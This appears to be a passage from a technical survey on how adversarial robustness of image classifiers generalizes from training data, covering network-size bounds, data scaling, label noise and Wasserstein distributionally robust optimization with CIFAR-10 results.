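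Li and colleagues proved that a network may need size exponential in d to be robust over the distribution, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. They place points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K positions along each, and give each grid point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other, so a single threshold on that coordinate classifies every point correctly. An adversary can move every point to exactly 1/2 in the last coordinate, so a robust classifier has to store the label of each of the K^(d−1) grid points separately.

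If networks of a certain size could do this for every choice of labels on the grid, their VC dimension would be at least K^(d−1). The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so they must have a number of parameters exponential in d. A counting argument extends the result to networks that may fail on up to 10% of the points.

If s is the pixelwise distance between the classes, the required number of parameters is at least of order

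$$s^{-(d-1)/6}.$$

For the dimension of CIFAR-10 and the smallest distance between its classes (0.212), this is more than 10^340. The figure applies to the hardest classes with that separation, and CIFAR-10 may be far easier.

**Data on a manifold.** Because images probably have a low effective dimension, Li and colleagues also studied data on a k-dimensional manifold within the d-dimensional space. The sufficient network size is then exponential in k instead of d, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. This result covers only perturbed inputs that stay on the manifold, but an ordinary attack can move an image off it.

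Some classes on a manifold also require a size exponential in k. In this case the lower bound is of order

$$\Big(s\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2},$$

which is useful only when s is below √(k/d). Li and colleagues cite evidence that MNIST has about 10 intrinsic dimensions, and the smallest distance between its classes is 0.737. With these values the expression is far below 1, so the bound does not require a large network for MNIST.

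Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that was certifiably correct on almost every CIFAR-10 training image even at a Euclidean radius of 1, about seven times their usual radius. It did much worse on test images. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but acknowledge that the experiment shows only that the network is large enough for the training images. The theorem of Li and colleagues allows for a network that fits any available sample and is still too small for the distribution.

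In that theorem, however, a larger network would not be enough either. The grid labels are arbitrary, so a learner would also have to see most of the grid points, as in the construction of Prach and Lampert. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) similarly relates network size to the number of training examples, but for ordinary accuracy in networks with one hidden layer. If representing a distribution requires width W, on the order of W² examples are enough to learn it at a fixed input dimension and accuracy. For some distributions, training on fewer than order W examples leads to poor accuracy on new data, whatever the size of the network.

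Wu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 allow a direct comparison. The first row uses a shorter training run and a PGD attack, while the other rows use AutoAttack.

| Change to training | Robust test accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From real images only to 90% generated images | 56.9% | 73.8% |
| Larger network | 71.3% | 72.2% |
| Training three times as long | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| Larger network and training five times as long | 71.3% | 75.0% |

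Data made by far the largest difference. Network size also matters, especially when data are plentiful. When Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size on up to a million generated images, the gains from adding more images eventually diminished. The best 1-Lipschitz network they cite combined generated data with a carefully designed training method and had a certified test accuracy of 78.1%.

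Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached a lower robust test error at their best point in training, even when trained on the original training set. But every width they tried showed robust overfitting, so limited capacity does not explain why robustness declines late in training.

### Scaling data and networks together

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more data and larger networks could take robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. The networks saw almost every image only once, so they had no small fixed sample to overfit. For a network with p parameters and n training images, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the test loss under attack with the formula

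$$L=\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The best use of extra computation was to increase p and n at similar rates when the images were high-quality, but to use more of it on network size when they were poor.

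Following these estimates, they trained a network on 300 million generated images and reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their largest run used a little over 10^21 operations, so the prediction extends the fitted curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond it.

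A small study with people gave a similar figure. They also disagreed with the original label on about 10% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed what the images seemed to show. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness under this attack is impossible and that attacks should produce only images that still fit their labels.

The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. The robust loss requires the original label even when an altered image of a horse looks like something else. The lowest possible robust loss on the CIFAR-10 training images is zero at this radius, so some classifier keeps the original label for every allowed alteration of every training image. That classifier would disagree with people about some of the altered images, but the human study doesn't rule out a similar classifier for new images.

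### Wrong labels in the training data

A network that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. Paleka and Sanyal prove that enough mislabelled points make any such classifier vulnerable over much of the distribution. Fitting those points robustly makes even more inputs vulnerable. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a training input at 0.2 is wrongly labelled 1. If the classifier outputs 1 only at that point, the adversary can reach it from any input between 0.1 and 0.3. Robust fitting requires the classifier to output 1 on that whole range, which makes every input between 0 and 0.4 vulnerable and doubles the share of inputs at risk from 20% to 40%.

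If a classifier robustly fits a mislabelled point, every correctly labelled input within 2r of that point is vulnerable to adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, 2r is about 0.063. But Yang and colleagues found that every test image lies at least 0.220 from every training image with a different label, even if that label is wrong. Robustly fitting the training set therefore does not force any errors on the test set at this radius. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem does not apply either, because in so many dimensions it requires an astronomically large sample.

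Wrong labels could still do harm indirectly, by making the network's function steeper or more irregular between training images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang that, in linear regression and in a simplified model of neural networks, fitting substantial noise increases both the Lipschitz constant and the error under attack. Wei and colleagues also list label noise among the explanations others have proposed for robust overfitting. For CIFAR-10, any such effect must depend on how a particular network interpolates between images, since the labels alone do not cause it.

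### Lower ordinary accuracy from limited data

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs as well. On some distributions, such as the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed, no amount of data can prevent this. Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2019 that a shortage of data can also cause the drop. Prach and Lampert describe the 2019 example as a regression problem in which adversarial training increases the error on new, unaltered inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues argued that self-training on unlabelled data can help.

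Prach and Lampert's sign patterns show how this can happen. An ordinary learner reads the label from the last coordinate and is always right. Adversarial training penalizes any use of that coordinate, because an attack can erase it. If the trained classifier ignores it completely, it has to guess on every pattern missing from the sample. With 50,000 examples in 23 dimensions, its ordinary accuracy would then be about 51%. If the sample contained every pattern, the classifier would be 100% accurate and fully robust, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears with unlimited data.

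Wu and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where their adversarially trained network had an ordinary accuracy of 77.2% with real images alone and 94.4% with 90% generated images. More data can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost in small-scale adversarial training, and an unavoidable conflict in the distribution cannot explain that part of the loss.

Adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard are still less accurate than ordinary models. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture, leaving out cases where only a related architecture was available. For pixelwise attacks, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Many of these models are old or were trained without extra data, so the averages do not show how much of the loss is unavoidable.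 The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any architecture, which was 99.5% accurate.

### When a perfect robust fit is harmless

A network can fit its training data almost perfectly under attack without a large gap between its robustness on that data and on new data. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simplified vision transformer with one attention layer, which sets how much weight each image patch gets, followed by a fixed linear layer. Earlier work had established similar results for linear classifiers and two-layer networks.

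Each input in their model consists of a few patches. One patch contains a signal, which is a fixed vector for each class. The two signal vectors have the same length m and are perpendicular. The remaining patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction except those of the signals. All labels are correct. The adversary can move each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to τ.

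Under the conditions of the theorem, adversarial training brings the robust training loss down to any chosen small value η. With high probability, the robust test error is then at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{(m-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

for some constant C. The attack has the same effect on this bound as shortening the signal from m to m − τ. Suppose the bound on ordinary test error, which has τ = 0, is one in 100 million. An adversary who can move each patch by half the signal's length raises it to one in 100.

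The theorem covers two ranges of τ. For small perturbations, training proceeds much as it would without an adversary, and the attention layer learns to favour the signal patch. For larger perturbations, up to a constant fraction of m, the attack prevents this, so the attention weights stay almost equal and the transformer behaves like a linear classifier. It can still be robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more examples.

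Fitting the noise does little harm because each patch has an enormous number of dimensions, so the noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to any noise the network has memorized. For n training examples, the theorem requires the dimension of a patch to be at least of order n⁴/η⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with 100 examples and η = 0.1, this is about 10¹², whereas a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

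The model also assumes that every example of a class contains the same signal, and that the signal is too strong for the adversary to erase. A few examples can therefore be enough to learn a robust rule that applies to all the others. In the sign-pattern construction, the features that survive an attack also determine the label, but each pattern has its own arbitrary label, so fitting one example robustly gives no information about the labels of other patterns.

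## Worst-case distributions near the sample

If the sample, treated as a distribution, is close enough to D, a classifier that does well on every distribution near the sample also does well on D. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) therefore minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions within a fixed distance of the sample.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of moving the weight of one so that it becomes the other. As before, a coupling π of P and Q serves as the transport plan. For an order p of at least 1,

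$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_\pi \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

W₁ is the average distance that weight moves, under the plan that minimizes this average. W₂ uses the root mean square distance instead, so long moves count for more. W_∞ is the longest distance that any weight moves, under the plan that minimizes this distance. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) let d be the distance between two inputs if their labels agree and infinity if they differ, so the adversary can't change labels.

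### Empirical robust risk as a worst case over distributions

With W_∞, DRO over a ball around the sample is the same problem as RERM. For any loss ℓ,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{z:\,d(z,x_i)\le r}\ell(z,y_i)\;=\;\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,S)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell].$$

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* cites a theorem that some plan always achieves the minimum in W_∞, so for any Q in the ball, one plan turns the sample into Q without moving any weight farther than r. All the weight from xᵢ ends up within r of xᵢ, where the loss is at most the supremum, so the right side is no larger than the left. It is also no smaller, because we can move each xᵢ to an input within r of it where the loss is as close to the supremum as we like, and the resulting distribution is in the ball.

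For a finite sample and an ordinary distance, the equality only requires the loss to be measurable, so that its expected values exist. The same equality is harder to prove with D in place of S, because the adversary must choose a bad z for every x at once, and this choice must be a measurable function. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* shows that, for the 0-1 loss, a measurable map moving each input by at most r achieves the worst case. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) extends the theory to any measurable loss that meets a technical condition. For movement costs that are not true distances, Chu proves the equality only up to an arbitrarily small increase in r.

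### Limits on average movement

A ball of finite order limits average movement, so the adversary can leave most points alone and move a few of them far. In the one-dimensional example with the threshold at 0.52, balls of radius 0.1 give these worst-case error rates:

| Ball | Around the five sample points | Around D |
|---|---|---|
| W_∞ | 0% | 20% |
| W₂ | 42% | 49% |
| W₁ | 54% | 63% |

Under W₁, the adversary first moves the points at 0.38 and 0.67 across the threshold, which uses 0.058 of the allowed average movement of 0.1. The remainder is enough to move about two thirds of the weight at 0.21, since a transport plan can split a point's weight. Chu notes that lowering the order p at a fixed radius never makes the worst case milder.

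Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, derive an exact formula for linear regression with squared error. For a weight vector β and a ball of radius δ, the worst-case loss is

$$\sup_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|x_i\cdot\beta-y_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,\qquad \Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\delta,\quad t_i\ge 0.$$

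Each tᵢ is the distance the adversary may move one example, and the limit applies to all of them together. Suppose two examples have errors of 0 and 2, and δ‖β‖∗ = 1. Without an adversary, the mean squared error is 2. Under W_∞ both errors grow by 1, and the mean rises to 5. Under W₂ the adversary moves only the second example, which adds √2 to its error and raises the mean to 5.8. For p below 2 the worst case is infinite, because squared error grows faster than the pth power of the distance moved.

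Pointwise robustness still gives some protection against average movement. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that if a distribution shifts by a Wasserstein distance of μ, the error after the shift is at most

$$\text{(robust risk at radius }R)+\frac{\mu}{R}$$

for any positive R. When the average movement is μ, at most a share μ/R of the weight can move farther than R, and the robust risk accounts for the rest. For the threshold at 0.52 and μ = 0.01, the best choice of R is about 0.07, which gives a bound of 28%. The true worst case is 20%.

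### When the sample covers the distribution

Suppose a new example (x, y) lies within s of a training point xᵢ with the same label, and the classifier outputs y everywhere within r + s of xᵢ. Any z within r of x is then within r + s of xᵢ by the triangle inequality, so the classifier outputs y at z too. The population robust risk at radius r is therefore at most the probability that a new example has no such training point within s.

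In the running example, every training point is robust at any radius below 0.14, so for r = 0.1 we can take s just below 0.04. The five neighbourhoods cover 40% of the inputs, which bounds the population robust risk at 60%, compared with a true value of 20%. Using each point's own robustness radius tightens the bound to exactly 20%. The point at 0.05 has a radius of 0.47, which is enough to guarantee robustness at r = 0.1 for every input below 0.42, and the point at 0.90 does the same for every input above 0.62.

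This calculation uses our knowledge of D. In practice, we would need fresh examples to estimate the uncovered share, and we could use the same examples to test the classifier directly.

The argument rarely helps with images, because a sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space far from any training point. With n samples in d dimensions, covering distances shrink only like n^(−1/d). This factor is 0.9965 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions. Halving it would take 2^3,072 times as many images.

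Under pixelwise distance, a ball of radius s is a cube with sides of length 2s, so n balls cover at most a fraction n(2s)^d of the d-dimensional unit cube of possible images. For 50,000 balls to cover even half of the unit cube, s must be at least 0.498. With s = 0.5, a single ball centred on a uniform mid-grey image covers all of it.

Real images do not fill the cube, so their covering distances may shrink faster. With 10 effective dimensions, the factor for the 60,000 MNIST images would be about a third. But on CIFAR-10, a classifier can be robust on every training image only at radii below 0.106, half the smallest distance between images of different classes. At r = 0.031, this limits s to below 0.075, so a test image would have to match a training image of its class to within 19 brightness steps in every pixel, which few separate photographs do.

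The same rate limits guarantees that require D to lie in a Wasserstein ball around the sample. Bai and colleagues bound the expected distance between D and the sample by a constant times n^(−1/d), for orders above 1 and below d/2. Their bound on the loss over D has a small failure probability only when nε^d is large, where ε is the extra radius. For ε = 1/2 in 3,072 dimensions, n must again have more than 900 digits. If labels are fixed, the distance is infinite whenever the sample's class proportions differ from D's, so the rate applies only within each class. Chu's worst-case generalization bound also needs a radius of order n^(−1/d).

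### The certificate of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

Sinha and colleagues avoid this rate because their guarantee doesn't need the ball around the sample to contain D. They choose a cost c(z, z₀) for changing z₀ into z, usually the squared distance, and write W_c for the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for every parameter setting θ, budget ρ and price γ at once,

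$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,D)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell_\theta]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\varepsilon_n(t).$$

- **The left side** is the worst expected loss over all distributions that the adversary can reach from D at an average cost of at most ρ.
- **γρ** is the adversary's budget multiplied by the price γ per unit of cost.
- **φ_γ(θ; zᵢ)** is the largest value of ℓ_θ(z) − γc(z, zᵢ) over all z. This is the worst loss near the training example zᵢ after the adversary pays for the change.
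- **ε_n(t)** allows for the difference between the sample average of φ_γ and its average over D. It shrinks like 1/√n and grows with the range of the loss, the confidence level and the complexity of the model class.

The proof starts from the definition of φ_γ, which implies that the loss at z is at most φ_γ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀). Averaging over a transport plan from D to P bounds the expected loss under P by γρ plus the average of φ_γ over D. By uniform convergence, this average is at most the sample average of φ_γ plus ε_n.

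For the threshold at 0.52 with squared distance and ρ = 0.01, the best γ is about 10.4. The first term is then 0.104 and the average of φ_γ over the five points is 0.312. Their sum, 0.416, is the W₂ entry for the sample in the table. The true worst case around D is 0.493, so ε_n would have to be at least 0.077. The theorem gives no finite ε_n for the class of all thresholds, because it measures complexity by how many functions are needed to approximate every loss in the class across all inputs at once, and the 0-1 losses of two different thresholds always differ by 1 somewhere. The certificate is therefore useful for losses that change gradually.

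Computing φ_γ also requires a smooth loss. If γ is large relative to how quickly the loss's gradient changes, the penalized loss has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. A large γ corresponds to a small budget, so the method certifies only small to moderate perturbations. In an MNIST experiment with smooth units instead of ReLUs, the chosen γ gave a single peak for 98% of the training images. For a given network, the certificate is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the adversary's perturbations to the training set at that γ.

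Sinha and colleagues concede that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and their plots of the certificate leave out ε_n. A fresh test sample avoids most of this problem. For a fixed classifier and a penalty γ chosen in advance, φ_γ is a bounded loss, so the Hoeffding margin, scaled to the loss's range, replaces ε_n. With ρ = r², the result also bounds the expected pointwise robust loss at radius r, because moving every input by at most r keeps the mean squared distance moved to at most r².

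### Newer guarantees without the covering rate

Researchers use Wasserstein balls whose radius shrinks as the sample size n grows to protect against overfitting, and balls of fixed radius to represent an adversary whose power does not depend on n.

For a Lipschitz loss of a linear predictor, the worst-case expected loss over a W₁ ball around the sample exceeds the sample loss by the ball's radius times the Lipschitz constant. The ball can therefore be far too small to contain D and still offset the amount by which the sample loss underestimates the true loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) applies this to predicting a chosen quantile, such as the 90th percentile. With a radius of order n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension, the worst-case loss near the sample is an upper confidence bound on the true loss for all linear predictors at once. Bai and colleagues report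 that *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a dimension-free guarantee for Lipschitz losses when the distribution has light tails, meaning extreme inputs are very rare.

Squared error on unbounded data is not Lipschitz, so bounds that require a Lipschitz loss do not apply to it. For linear regression, Stefansson and colleagues prove that the prediction error at the training inputs shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2), or 1/n when few coefficients matter and the inputs meet a further condition. These rates hold for every order from 2 to infinity, and one can set the radius without knowing the noise level. They do not bound the error on new inputs.

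**Fixed balls.** Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, cover the case closest to adversarial training. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and some β, is Lipschitz in the input, and comes from a class that finitely many functions can approximate to any accuracy. If a learner minimizes the worst-case loss near the sample exactly, its worst-case loss near D exceeds the best in the class by less than

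$$4D_n+\varepsilon\quad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1-e^{-\varepsilon^2n/(2\beta^2)}.$$

D_n measures the complexity of the class. For β = 1, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is only 0.011.

The bound does not depend on the radius. Birrell and Shen point out that an earlier bound for W_p balls contains the factor r^(−(p−1)), which is about 32 for p = 2 and r = 0.031, and that some other bounds do not tend to zero at a fixed radius. Their theorem covers pointwise adversarial training as a special case, as well as softer constraints under which the adversary can leave the ball for an extra penalty. A second theorem, for classification, covers an adversary that can give some examples more weight as well as alter them.

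The bound now depends on network size instead of input dimension. If a class with k parameters needs about (1/η)^k functions to approximate all its losses to within η, then 4D_n is about 43√(k/n) in the pointwise case. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 180,000 examples per parameter, but image networks usually have far more parameters than training images. For the class of all Lipschitz functions, the integral that defines D_n diverges in two or more dimensions. The theorem guarantees convergence for classes of moderate size, but its bound is too large to be useful for a large network trained on CIFAR-10.

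### Measurements on image networks

Bai and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lose when an attack only has to respect an average limit. Their attack changes each image in proportion to the size of the loss gradient there, and it spends nothing on images that the network already misclassifies. They applied it to leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench:

| Perturbation measure | Radius | Average accuracy, pointwise attack | Average accuracy, W₂ attack |
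|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 8/255 | 57.7% | 45.5% |
| Euclidean distance | 1/2 | 75.8% | 61.7% |

Bai and colleagues found consistent results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Measured accuracy depends on the loss that guides the attack. When the W₂ attack used a standard loss, which also rewards changes to images that are already misclassified, accuracy under pixelwise changes appeared to be 79.0%, although the W₂ adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one.

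They also estimated the worst-case loss without running a full attack. For a small radius δ, it is approximately the ordinary loss plus δ times the mean gradient size for W_∞, or the root mean square gradient size for W₂. Computing the resulting bounds on accuracy took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds per 100 images, whereas AutoAttack took 3 to 40 minutes. The approximation can fail at larger radii. For pixelwise changes of 8/255, the estimated lower bound on accuracy was above the measured accuracy for some networks.

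Training against the W₂ attack recovers part of the loss. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, took five networks that already withstood pointwise attacks and trained them for up to 20 more passes on the original CIFAR-10 images. The table gives test accuracy before and after, with a radius of 8/255 and a 20-step attack:

| Data used for the original training | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | W₂ attack |
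|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (second network) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Extra photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million generated images | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 20 million generated images (second network) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

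All five networks became more robust to the W₂ attack and slightly less accurate on unaltered images. Pointwise robustness improved only for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It fell for the other three, which had been trained on much larger datasets, and Bai and colleagues attribute this drop to further training on just the original 50,000 images.
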